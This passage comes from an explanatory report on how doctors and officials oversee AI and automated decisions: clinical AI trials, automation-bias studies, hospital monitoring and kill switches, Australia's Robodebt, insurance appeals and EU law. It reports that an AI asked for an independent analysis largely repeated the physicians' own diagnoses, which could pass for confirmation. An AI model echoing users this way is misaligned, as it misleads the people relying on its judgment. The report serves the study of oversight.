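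4. The doctor rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

Researchers also offered eligible patients laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia as a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. A fault in the record system initially put the original plan first every time, so the doctors' ratings come from the 491 visits after researchers fixed the fault.

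Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after seeing the AI's advice, and in 95% of visits they said it had helped them provide better care. But the doctors who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the AI reduced that share by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. It did reduce the share of plans that left out a needed medicine, by 2.5 points.

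Three academic doctors then rated the plans for 59 of the patients from written records alone. In their judgment, the AI had cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The doctors who had examined these patients found a reduction of 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had picked these 59 because the first ratings were unusually high or had changed a lot, so the exact numbers don't apply to patients in general. But the difference shows that doctors who have only read about a patient can rate the same revisions much more favorably than doctors who have examined the patient.

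The AI's advice had mixed effects on laboratory testing. It led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests but to add others for urinary infections and anaemia. One of the 27 additional anaemia tests was positive. In one case, the AI advised confirming that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker deleted the test and kept the drug, and the patient did have malaria.

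Health workers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. Abaluck and colleagues used another model, GPT-5, to compare each recommendation with the examining doctor's plan. Health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought them closer to the doctor's plan, and 34% of those that would have taken them further from it. Their freedom to reject the AI's recommendations therefore provided little protection against bad advice.

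The doctor's plan is an imperfect standard. The doctors failed to order tests for most patients who turned out to have anaemia or a urinary infection. Much of the disagreement with the academic doctors seemed to concern high blood pressure, for which the AI encouraged more care. The examining doctors may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep up the treatment, or may have undervalued a benefit that would take years to appear.

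The Nigerian result may not hold in Kenya. The Nigerian health workers had a different role, received the AI's comments only once per patient, and knew that their plans would not affect treatment. In Kenya, Penda had spent months adjusting its alerts and coaching its staff. Still, the Nigerian study gives a concrete reason to doubt that care improves as much as the notes seem to.

### Was the Kenyan trial too small?

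Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, told Michigan Public that treatment failures are "just too rare in primary care" and that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The researchers had designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for a tool that only gives advice. Under the same assumptions, a trial would need roughly 50,000 patients to reliably detect a reduction as large as the adjusted result suggests, and more to detect a smaller one.

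Other features of the trial may have hidden some benefit. Clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and could share what they learned. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, so they may have had less room to improve than clinicians elsewhere. Two weeks is also too short to see the benefits of treating high blood pressure.

Size does not explain everything, though. The trial found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. These measures reflect actual care more closely than a rating of the notes does, although some involved few patients. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's authors, points out that many common illnesses get better by themselves. A clinician can make a better decision about such a patient without changing the outcome.

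AI Consult probably improves some decisions, improves the notes by more, and has at most a modest effect on patients' health over two weeks. The trial's results make it unlikely that the tool halves treatment failures, but they are consistent with either a reduction of a quarter or no reduction. A small benefit could still justify the tool, because the model costs about four cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower with the AI, though neither figure includes the cost of building and maintaining the software.

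Penda could narrow the uncertainty more cheaply than with a trial of 139,000 patients. It could have doctors re-examine a random sample of patients from both groups, as Abaluck and colleagues did, without telling the doctors which clinicians had the AI. Treatment errors are far more common than treatment failures, so about 2,000 patients could be enough to detect a drop from 57% to 49%. This would show whether the improvement in the notes extends to the care patients receive, though it would not measure their health.

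## Doctors asked to overrule a wrong AI

In the Kenyan clinics, software checked clinicians' decisions for mistakes. In many hospitals, AI instead proposes a diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor is supposed to notice when it is wrong.

A mistake that nobody notices leaves no record, so researchers plant errors, as in the surgical simulations. They give doctors cases with known answers, attach advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong, and count how often the doctors follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. A wrong suggestion cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to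 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

Planted errors are far more common in these studies than errors are in products that a hospital would buy, and the doctors know they are being studied. The design therefore measures what happens when advice is wrong, but provides little evidence of how often patients come to harm.

### Wrong advice from ChatGPT

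*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half, chosen at random, received error-free recommendations, while the rest received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

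| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the reasoning score was 14 percentage points lower with the flawed advice (95% confidence interval 8 to 20).

That average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases in the flawed group came with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger still. Even so, on the same assumption, physicians in the flawed group put the right diagnosis first in roughly six out of ten of the cases with planted errors.

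The trial had no group working without AI. Correct advice probably raised the comparison group's scores, so some of the 14-point difference may come from the other physicians not getting that help, rather than from the errors harming their performance.

### A traffic light on the advice

The AI course had evidently not been enough, so the researchers next changed what physicians saw on the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested two nudges together. The trial randomised 72 physicians. As before, they had AI training and worked on six cases, and three of the recommendations contained errors, but this time the recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light with a numerical accuracy rating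 for each recommendation. Physicians who saw the nudges scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result is encouraging, though the interval includes a benefit too small to matter much. Because the trial tested both prompts at once, it can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because a benchmark score shows only that some answers will be wrong, not which ones.

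The researchers call the prompts a "behavioral nudge," but the traffic light also gave physicians new information. Its colour came from the average rating of three language models from different families, so it served as an automated check on ChatGPT's output. It may work less well on ChatGPT's natural mistakes. The researchers introduced the errors in the trial deliberately, so the other models were not especially likely to make them too. Gorbett and colleagues found that models share many of their natural mistakes about factual claims, and a mistake made by ChatGPT and all three rating models would get a green light. A doctor might then look less carefully than with no light at all.

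### An AI that stopped working

Physicians in both trials judged one recommendation at a time. A hospital also needs someone to notice if a previously reliable tool gets worse, perhaps after a software update. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) tested whether physicians would notice. The consultant Mark Neely summarises it in *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026).

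Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The AI's reliability dropped in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly.

A physician who accepted every answer would have scored about 90% at the start and 0% at the end. The group therefore rejected many correct answers while the AI was working, and well over half of its answers once it was always wrong. They were better at rejecting individual mistakes than at recognising that the AI kept making them. The last stage was also hard because the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues.

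Some of the physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. This technique, called *cognitive forcing*, is often proposed to reduce automation bias, but it did not improve performance. In the last stage, physicians who judged first scored 52%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. With 48 people split between the two groups, the gap may be due to chance. Forming an opinion first can only protect doctors against a wrong AI answer if they are fairly sure of that opinion, and heart sounds are difficult to classify. More than a third of the participants were still in training, and real tools rarely fail so abruptly.

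*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) also compared the two orders, with 43 US physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis and 27 who saw it first. The AI, a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration, and the physician each analysed a written case. The AI then produced a table of where they agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

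Physicians scored 75% before using the AI. Those who answered first and then consulted the AI rose to 82%, and those who saw the AI first scored 85%. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, although the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. After physicians in the answer-first group consulted the AI, their scores on those decisions rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

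Judging first had an unexpected drawback, because the physicians gave the AI their answers along with the case and it tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% when the AI had. A physician could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. Software could prevent it by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's, and hiding the result until the physician has answered.

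### Improving on poor advice

Doctors did much better in a study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) made enough errors that the researchers did not need to plant any. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the treatment doctors had given, but that advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems.

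The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex cases and asked them to choose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had rated every option beforehand. Physicians who saw the AI's recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%.

The doctors did this largely by adjusting the advice. When it was poor, they often chose a neighbouring option, such as the same drugs with a little less fluid. These choices were optimal far more often than choices further from the advice. Such a compromise isn't possible when a heart sound must be judged either normal or abnormal. One physician felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision" and spent longer thinking about the patient.

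The physicians still showed automation bias. They chose the AI's exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8% for physicians who had not seen it, and bad advice swayed them about as much as good advice. Their 56.3% was not significantly better than the 47.1% physicians achieved without AI. Two softer formats, which listed several options to consider or to avoid, did no better than no advice.

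Other studies also suggest that the mammogram results are near the extreme. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested AI advice in pathology and found a rate of about 7% for automation bias in its purest form. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reported a trial in real consultations, where an analysis could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show how the doctors would have responded to a wrong suggestion.

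### When a reviewer improves on the machine

Simple arithmetic explains much of the variation. Let *p* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. After review, the share of right answers is:

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

This is higher than *p* when the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers, which means:

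*c*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one to improve accuracy. At 99%, the ratio has to be more than 99. The sepsis model was right in about 32% of the complex cases, so the ratio only has to be more than about one half, and even a reviewer who changed answers at random could help if the replacements were good.

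| | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Doctors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds, AI working | 90% | 81% | – |
| Heart sounds, AI always wrong | 0% | 58% | – |
| Complex sepsis cases (Sivaraman and colleagues) | 32% | 56% | 47% |
| Written diagnostic cases (Everett and colleagues) | 87% | 82–85% | 75% |

The rows use different measures, so only figures in the same row can be compared. Doctors improved on the AI when it performed poorly, but when it performed well they either made no measurable difference or made the results worse.

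In the heart-sound study, review lowered accuracy by 9 points when the AI was working and raised it by 58 when the AI had failed completely. If every error is equally harmful, these figures mean that review would be worthwhile only if the AI was in total failure more than about 13% of the time, and no hospital would keep a tool that failed that often. Real reviewers may do better than this if the errors they catch are the dangerous ones.

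Some people conclude that doctors should leave the decision to AI. A JAMA essay from August 2026 argued that when AI consistently outperforms humans, "AI alone surpasses human-AI hybrids," Medical Economics reports. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the chief executive of a health technology company were among those who wrote it, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. The same article cites a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority. Physicians, like Khosla and the executive, have an interest in who decides.

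The essay's argument is weakest at the word "consistently." The sepsis model beat doctors on average, so it would have looked ready to work alone, but it gave poor advice in the complex cases where doctors most need help. Before removing the reviewer, a hospital would have to show that the AI is better on each kind of case the reviewer now sees.

### Who answers for the machine's mistakes

In *Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) object to the way regulators use doctors as a safeguard. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. In the article's example, an AI tool flags a thyroid scan as probable cancer, but the specialist sees a harmless cyst. If the specialist accepts the AI's answer, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. A specialist who overrides it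 has to write a justification and reassure the patient, and is liable for the delay if the AI turns out to be right.

The doctor therefore carries the risk of a product that somebody else built and the doctor can't inspect. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and relies on busy clinicians to detect errors in complex software while caring for patients. US professional policy also holds doctors responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards said in 2024 that the physician "should be held accountable for any harms that occur" (quoted in Ashoo, 2026, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*).

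Wrong advice from people can also mislead doctors. In the surgical simulation, where no computer was involved, most of the discouraged students did not challenge the surgeon's wrong instruction. None of the planted-error trials included a comparison group of doctors who got the same wrong advice from a human colleague, so the results may not be specific to AI and can't show whether it misleads doctors more than a person would. But even if the effect on each doctor is the same, a faulty model can repeat one mistake in every hospital that uses it, reaching far more patients than a mistaken colleague would.

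Another reply is that the problem lies in how doctors and AI work together, which designers can change. Everett and colleagues provide the best support for this. Their structured chatbot raised physicians' scores by 7 to 10 points, whereas an earlier study with the same cases found no significant benefit from an ordinary chatbot. However, they planted no errors in the AI's advice, and the AI was very good at these cases. The trial therefore shows how doctors can get more from sound advice, but not whether the same design protects them when the advice is bad.

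Separating doctors' accountability for treatment from responsibility for the software would resolve much of the dispute. The physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that clinicians must continue to weigh a patient's circumstances and take responsibility for the outcome, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). A doctor can do that without also having to detect that a recent update made the model worse. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes a similar division, in which developers would document a tool's limits and validate updates, hospitals would test and monitor it locally, and clinicians would interpret its output for each patient.

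### Checks that do not depend on one reader

Hospitals seem to do little of this monitoring. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Some may have had one without reporting it.

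**Planted test cases.** Airports test baggage screeners by inserting the image of a weapon into an X-ray of an ordinary bag. The software then displays a notice that the image was a test and records whether the screener caught it. Neely suggests that organisations test the people who review AI outputs in the same way, by planting known errors and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

The planted-error trials show that such tests can expose a weakness nobody would otherwise see, but not that regular testing makes doctors more vigilant. A hospital would also need many test cases to judge an individual doctor. A doctor who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so it makes more sense to pool results across a department. A false recommendation in a current patient's record could lead to the wrong treatment, so the software must reveal it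 before anyone can act on it, or the test must use past patients' records.

A hospital that monitors performance across thousands of decisions can see patterns that no single doctor sees. In the heart-sound study, the accuracy figures imply that the physicians' final answers differed from the AI's at most 29% of the time at the start and at least 58% of the time at the end. A log of disagreements would have shown the rate at least doubling, although only six physicians remarked that anything had changed.

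To detect a subtler decline, a hospital has to compare the AI's answers with confirmed diagnoses. Suppose it checks 50 answers at a time and investigates if 11 or more are wrong. If the AI is normally right 90% of the time, about one batch in a hundred would cause a false alarm. If its accuracy fell to 60%, the next batch would almost certainly trigger an investigation. If it fell to 80%, only about 42% of batches would, so the hospital would probably need more than one batch to detect the decline.

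Checks also have to cover some answers that nobody doubted. If the AI calls a thyroid nodule harmless and the doctor agrees, there will be no biopsy to prove them wrong. The law professor Nicholson Price recommends spot checks or audits of random samples, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). An accurate tool can still make care worse if doctors override it at the wrong moments, and Price also told Michigan Law that hospitals should monitor how well the human and the AI perform together.

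**Conditions for suspension.** Monitoring achieves little unless the hospital acts on bad results. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for AI tools, from supplying information to managing care adaptively. If the conditions that justified a tool's level no longer hold, the hospital would block the tool's actions, move it down a level or suspend it. For example, a tool that prepares drug orders for a doctor to approve could go back to giving advice. Nobody has yet shown that this scheme makes care safer.

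Some evidence exists on a smaller version, in which the software withholds its answer on individual cases where it is unreliable. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this limited the damage from bad advice but led clinicians to miss more cases of disease. Showing no answer therefore still influences doctors, who may read it as reassurance, much as they might read the absence of an alert.

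Some hospitals now plan how to switch off an AI tool before they start using it. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) describes this practice at Parkview Health, a US hospital group, and other organisations. The practice is sensible, but there is no outcome data on it so far. Under European guidance, the people who oversee a high-risk system should likewise have the authority and the technical means to deactivate it.

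The MCAS crashes showed that a switch is of limited use to people who first have to work out what has gone wrong. A hospital can avoid that problem by deciding in advance which monitoring result triggers a shutdown, who may order one, including at night, and how the wards will be told. Staff also need a way to work without the tool, and practice working that way, since doctors who have relied on an AI for years may have lost some of the skill it replaced. After a shutdown, the hospital has to find the patients the faulty tool has already assessed, which it can do only if it recorded what the AI advised and what the doctor did.

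## Appeals against automated debts: Australia's Robodebt

A doctor who doubts an AI's advice can reject it before treating the patient. When a government uses software to decide that someone owes it money, that person usually learns of the decision from a letter and then has to appeal. Appeals can correct errors that both software and staff have missed, but only for people who realise something is wrong and can prove it.

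Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of being overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, used an inaccurate and unlawful calculation that government lawyers had doubted before the scheme began. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, traced what happened to their warning and the many that followed. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." All Robodebt sums are in Australian dollars.

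### How half a year's work became a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Someone who earns nothing in a fortnight can claim the full amount for that fortnight, however much they earned earlier in the year. The tax office had records only of what each employer had paid over a longer period, often the whole tax year.

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared the two sets of records for years. Its staff used to pick about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year, check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Robodebt replaced most of this work with software:

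1. The software compared the income an employer had reported to the tax office with what the person had declared to the department.
2. If the two differed, the department sent a letter telling the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person did not reply, agreed with the employer's figure or could not explain the difference, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period.
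4. If the average was high enough to reduce the person's benefit in a fortnight, the software treated part of that benefit as an overpayment and raised a debt. The department could add a 10% penalty.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in that fortnight. (The real rules were more complicated.) A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, correctly reports that she has no income, and receives $500 a fortnight for the second half. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $26,000 that year, without saying when she left.

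| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What the software assumes she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit the software thinks she was due | No claim | $50 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $450 |

The software charges her $450 for each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850. The penalty raises this to $6,435, almost all of the $6,500 she received, although she owes nothing. Replying honestly could make things worse, because if she confirmed that she had earned $26,000, the software would average it. The letters did not warn people of this.

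Averaging works for people with steady pay, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal jobs. It also works poorly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, according to an article on Austaxpolicy. The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme started. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*.

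Robodebt also made a debt the default outcome when someone did not reply, whereas the department previously still had to establish the debt. In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of people did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them. Some letters went to old addresses, and the department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. Those who did reply might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

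### Where the warnings went

The first warning came from lawyers at a second department, Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law. In late 2014 they advised that averaging might not be consistent with that law. A briefing for ministers in February 2015 therefore said that the plan would need new legislation. Within two weeks of a minister signing the briefing, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that left out averaging, said that no legislation was necessary, and claimed that the way of assessing income would not change. Cabinet approved the proposal, and the lawyers' concern never reached most of the people who made that decision.

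Staff objected too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, complained in early 2016 that her team was being asked "to ignore evidence that no debt exists" (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). She persisted and escalated, as speaking-up courses teach people to do. She told her supervisor, an internal help desk and her director, and in early 2017 she emailed Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department. The Royal Commission found that Campbell did not engage with Taylor's concerns. In July 2017 a tax office official asked the department to "cease and desist" from using the tax office's data until it explained how it was using them, but the data matching continued.

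By then newspapers were running many stories about false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, had opened an inquiry. Social Services obtained a new legal opinion from one of its own lawyers, who advised that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort." The department gave the ombudsman this opinion but withheld the one from 2014. When the ombudsman's office pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely said that the plan had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns.

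In an April 2017 report, the ombudsman criticised the scheme's technical faults but concluded that its rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials cited the report against critics for the next two years. The inquiry therefore did more harm than no inquiry would have, because it gave the government an apparently independent answer to every later objection. In 2019 the ombudsman's office drafted a section on whether the scheme was legal, but removed it after Human Services objected.

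People with debts could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. He had asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written reply left two questions unanswered. The department then decided it had no grounds to challenge his ruling, but kept averaging other people's income. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews later admitted she had never read the ruling.

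In 2018, the Department of Social Services asked an outside law firm for advice, partly in response to an article by Carney. In a draft delivered that August, the firm advised that the law did not permit averaging of this kind. The department paid the bill but did not have the advice finalised or act on it.

Two women's lawsuits in the Federal Court finally forced the government to address whether the debts were lawful. When the first, Ms Masterton, sued in February 2019, Human Services recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. Government lawyers warned in March that averaging could not establish a debt like hers, but the department took five months to ask the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. Deanna Amato filed the second case in June. On 24 September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without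 further evidence.

The responsible minister saw that advice only on 29 October, and announced on 19 November that the government would stop raising debts solely by averaging. Nearly five years after the first legal advice, the government settled Amato's case and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt.

Most earlier objections had ended up with the two departments that ran the scheme, which could ignore them or settle them one at a time without the public finding out. The court cases threatened the scheme more because a judgment would have been public and would have applied to everyone's averaged debts.

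### Correcting a debt and correcting the rule

Carney's ruling was one of many. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) reports that the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022, while in about 114 others it accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. The department appealed none of the 431. In May 2018 its lawyers advised against one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena." The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so people with false debts could not find out that others had already won.

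This left the tribunal correcting debts while the department continued to issue false ones. Suppose a faulty rule creates 100,000 false debts, 1% of the people affected appeal, and every appeal succeeds. The tribunal has decided every case correctly, but 99,000 false debts remain. The department can lose all 1,000 appeals and keep the scheme running, and may even prefer to lose them quietly. Changing the rule would prevent new false debts, and reopening past cases would cancel the other 99,000.

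For the rule to change, somebody has to notice that the same fault keeps appearing, and somebody with authority over the rule has to act. The tribunal that replaced the old one in October 2024 has more power to make this happen. Kyrou, the judge who led the old tribunal, describes the main changes:

- The tribunal's president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that emerge from its cases.
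- The president can send an important case to a senior panel, whose decisions other members must take into account in similar cases.
- The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing.
- It must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law.

Kyrou thinks that with these powers the tribunal would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017. That is plausible, since Carney's ruling would have been public and the department could not have stayed away. But Kyrou accepts that the department could have avoided a panel decision by offering to settle, much as it tried to do with Masterton. The new powers also depend on somebody appealing.

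The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit them. An expert could have found the fault in Robodebt's formula by examining it, without speaking to anyone who had a debt. The Australian Government accepted all of the Commission's recommendations, some only in principle.

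### Refunds, compensation and blame

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund the averaged debts that people had paid and cancel the rest. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. The scheme was budgeted to save $4.77 billion, but it saved about $406 million and cost $971 million to run and wind up, a net loss of $565 million before the latest compensation.

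Those figures do not include the worst of the harm. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the scheme pursued them for debts, and it was confident there had been other such deaths.

An early class action settled for $112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the settlement had not taken into account, and lawyers reopened the matter. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). The government proposed to exempt the money from tax and from the income tests for benefits (AAP, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*), and parliament passed the bill in September (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).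 Without the exemption, some people might have lost benefits because they received compensation for a false debt. The company that funded the case has gone to the appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It reversed that decision after an inspector found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest. Its report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former officials had acted corruptly. Mark Withnell had misled Social Services staff in 2015 about whether the scheme would use averaging, and Serena Wilson had misled the ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister who took the plan to Cabinet and later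 became prime minister. It referred no one to prosecutors because there was not enough admissible evidence.

The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why the plan no longer needed new legislation. The anti-corruption commission replied that the plan was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio in a few weeks of budget meetings, and that a minister in that position had to rely on the departments' assurances. Even if that excuses him, it shows that ministerial approval was a weak check, because a minister with so little time can catch only the problems that officials choose to point out.

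### Why successful appeals do not reveal the error rate

In the United States, people appeal in much larger numbers against decisions by Medicare Advantage plans. These are private insurance plans, funded by the government, mainly for people aged 65 and over. They often require a doctor to get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed what happened to these requests in 2024:

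| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 53 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appealed | About 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Overturned in full or in part | About 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

The shares were similar the year before, when patients or doctors appealed against 11.7% of denials and won 81.7% of those appeals. The figures do not separate decisions by software from decisions by people.

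The 80.7% success rate applies only to the 11.5% of denials that were appealed, so successful appeals make up 9.3% of all denials. Nobody re-examined the 88.5% that went unchallenged. The share of all denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from about 9%, if every unchallenged denial was right, to about 98%, if every one was wrong.

Appealed denials are not a random sample of all denials. A doctor is more likely to appeal when the case is strong, which would make the unchallenged denials more accurate than the challenged ones. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal, or don't know that they can. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor included a document missing from the original claim, even if the insurer correctly judged the evidence it had.

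Finding the error rate requires checking a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US health department checked such a sample from one week of denials by 15 of the largest insurers in June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. If that rate still held in 2024, insurers wrongly denied about 530,000 requests that year. Even if every successful appeal corrected one of these errors, about 150,000 would have gone uncorrected. These are rough figures, because the error rate may have changed since 2019.

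The two rates are easy to confuse. A 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth alleged that an algorithm for predicting how much care patients need after leaving hospital had a 90% error rate, because nine in ten appeals against the resulting denials succeeded. It also alleged that only about one patient in 500 appealed. If so, the 90% figure is little evidence about the denials that patients didn't appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

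Robodebt's error rate caused similar confusion. In early 2017 the department revealed that about 80% of its first letters had ended in a debt. Critics described the other 20% as the error rate, but the department denied that these letters were errors. The true error rate could have been far higher than 20%, because many of the debts in the 80% were based on averaged income.

### What European law requires

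Two EU laws give people rights against automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated processing of personal data in general. The AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that help public authorities grant, reduce or reclaim benefits.

| Provision | What it provides | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on significant decisions made solely by automated means, with a right to human intervention and to contest them | Since 25 May 2018 |
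| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A right to an explanation of a harmful decision based on a high-risk system's output | Formally from 2 August 2026, but probably with little effect before December 2027 |

The duties in Article 14 were due to start for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them. The postponement does not cover Article 86, but it does cover the rules that Article 86 depends on to define which systems are high-risk.

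Article 22 of the GDPR permits a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In the third, which would cover most decisions about benefits, the law itself must contain suitable safeguards.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if no human takes a meaningful part in the decision. In 2017 the Australian government added a manual step before the software could average anyone's income. Under European regulators' guidance, such a step would take the decision outside Article 22 if a clerk really reconsidered each case, but not if the clerk merely approved the software's result.

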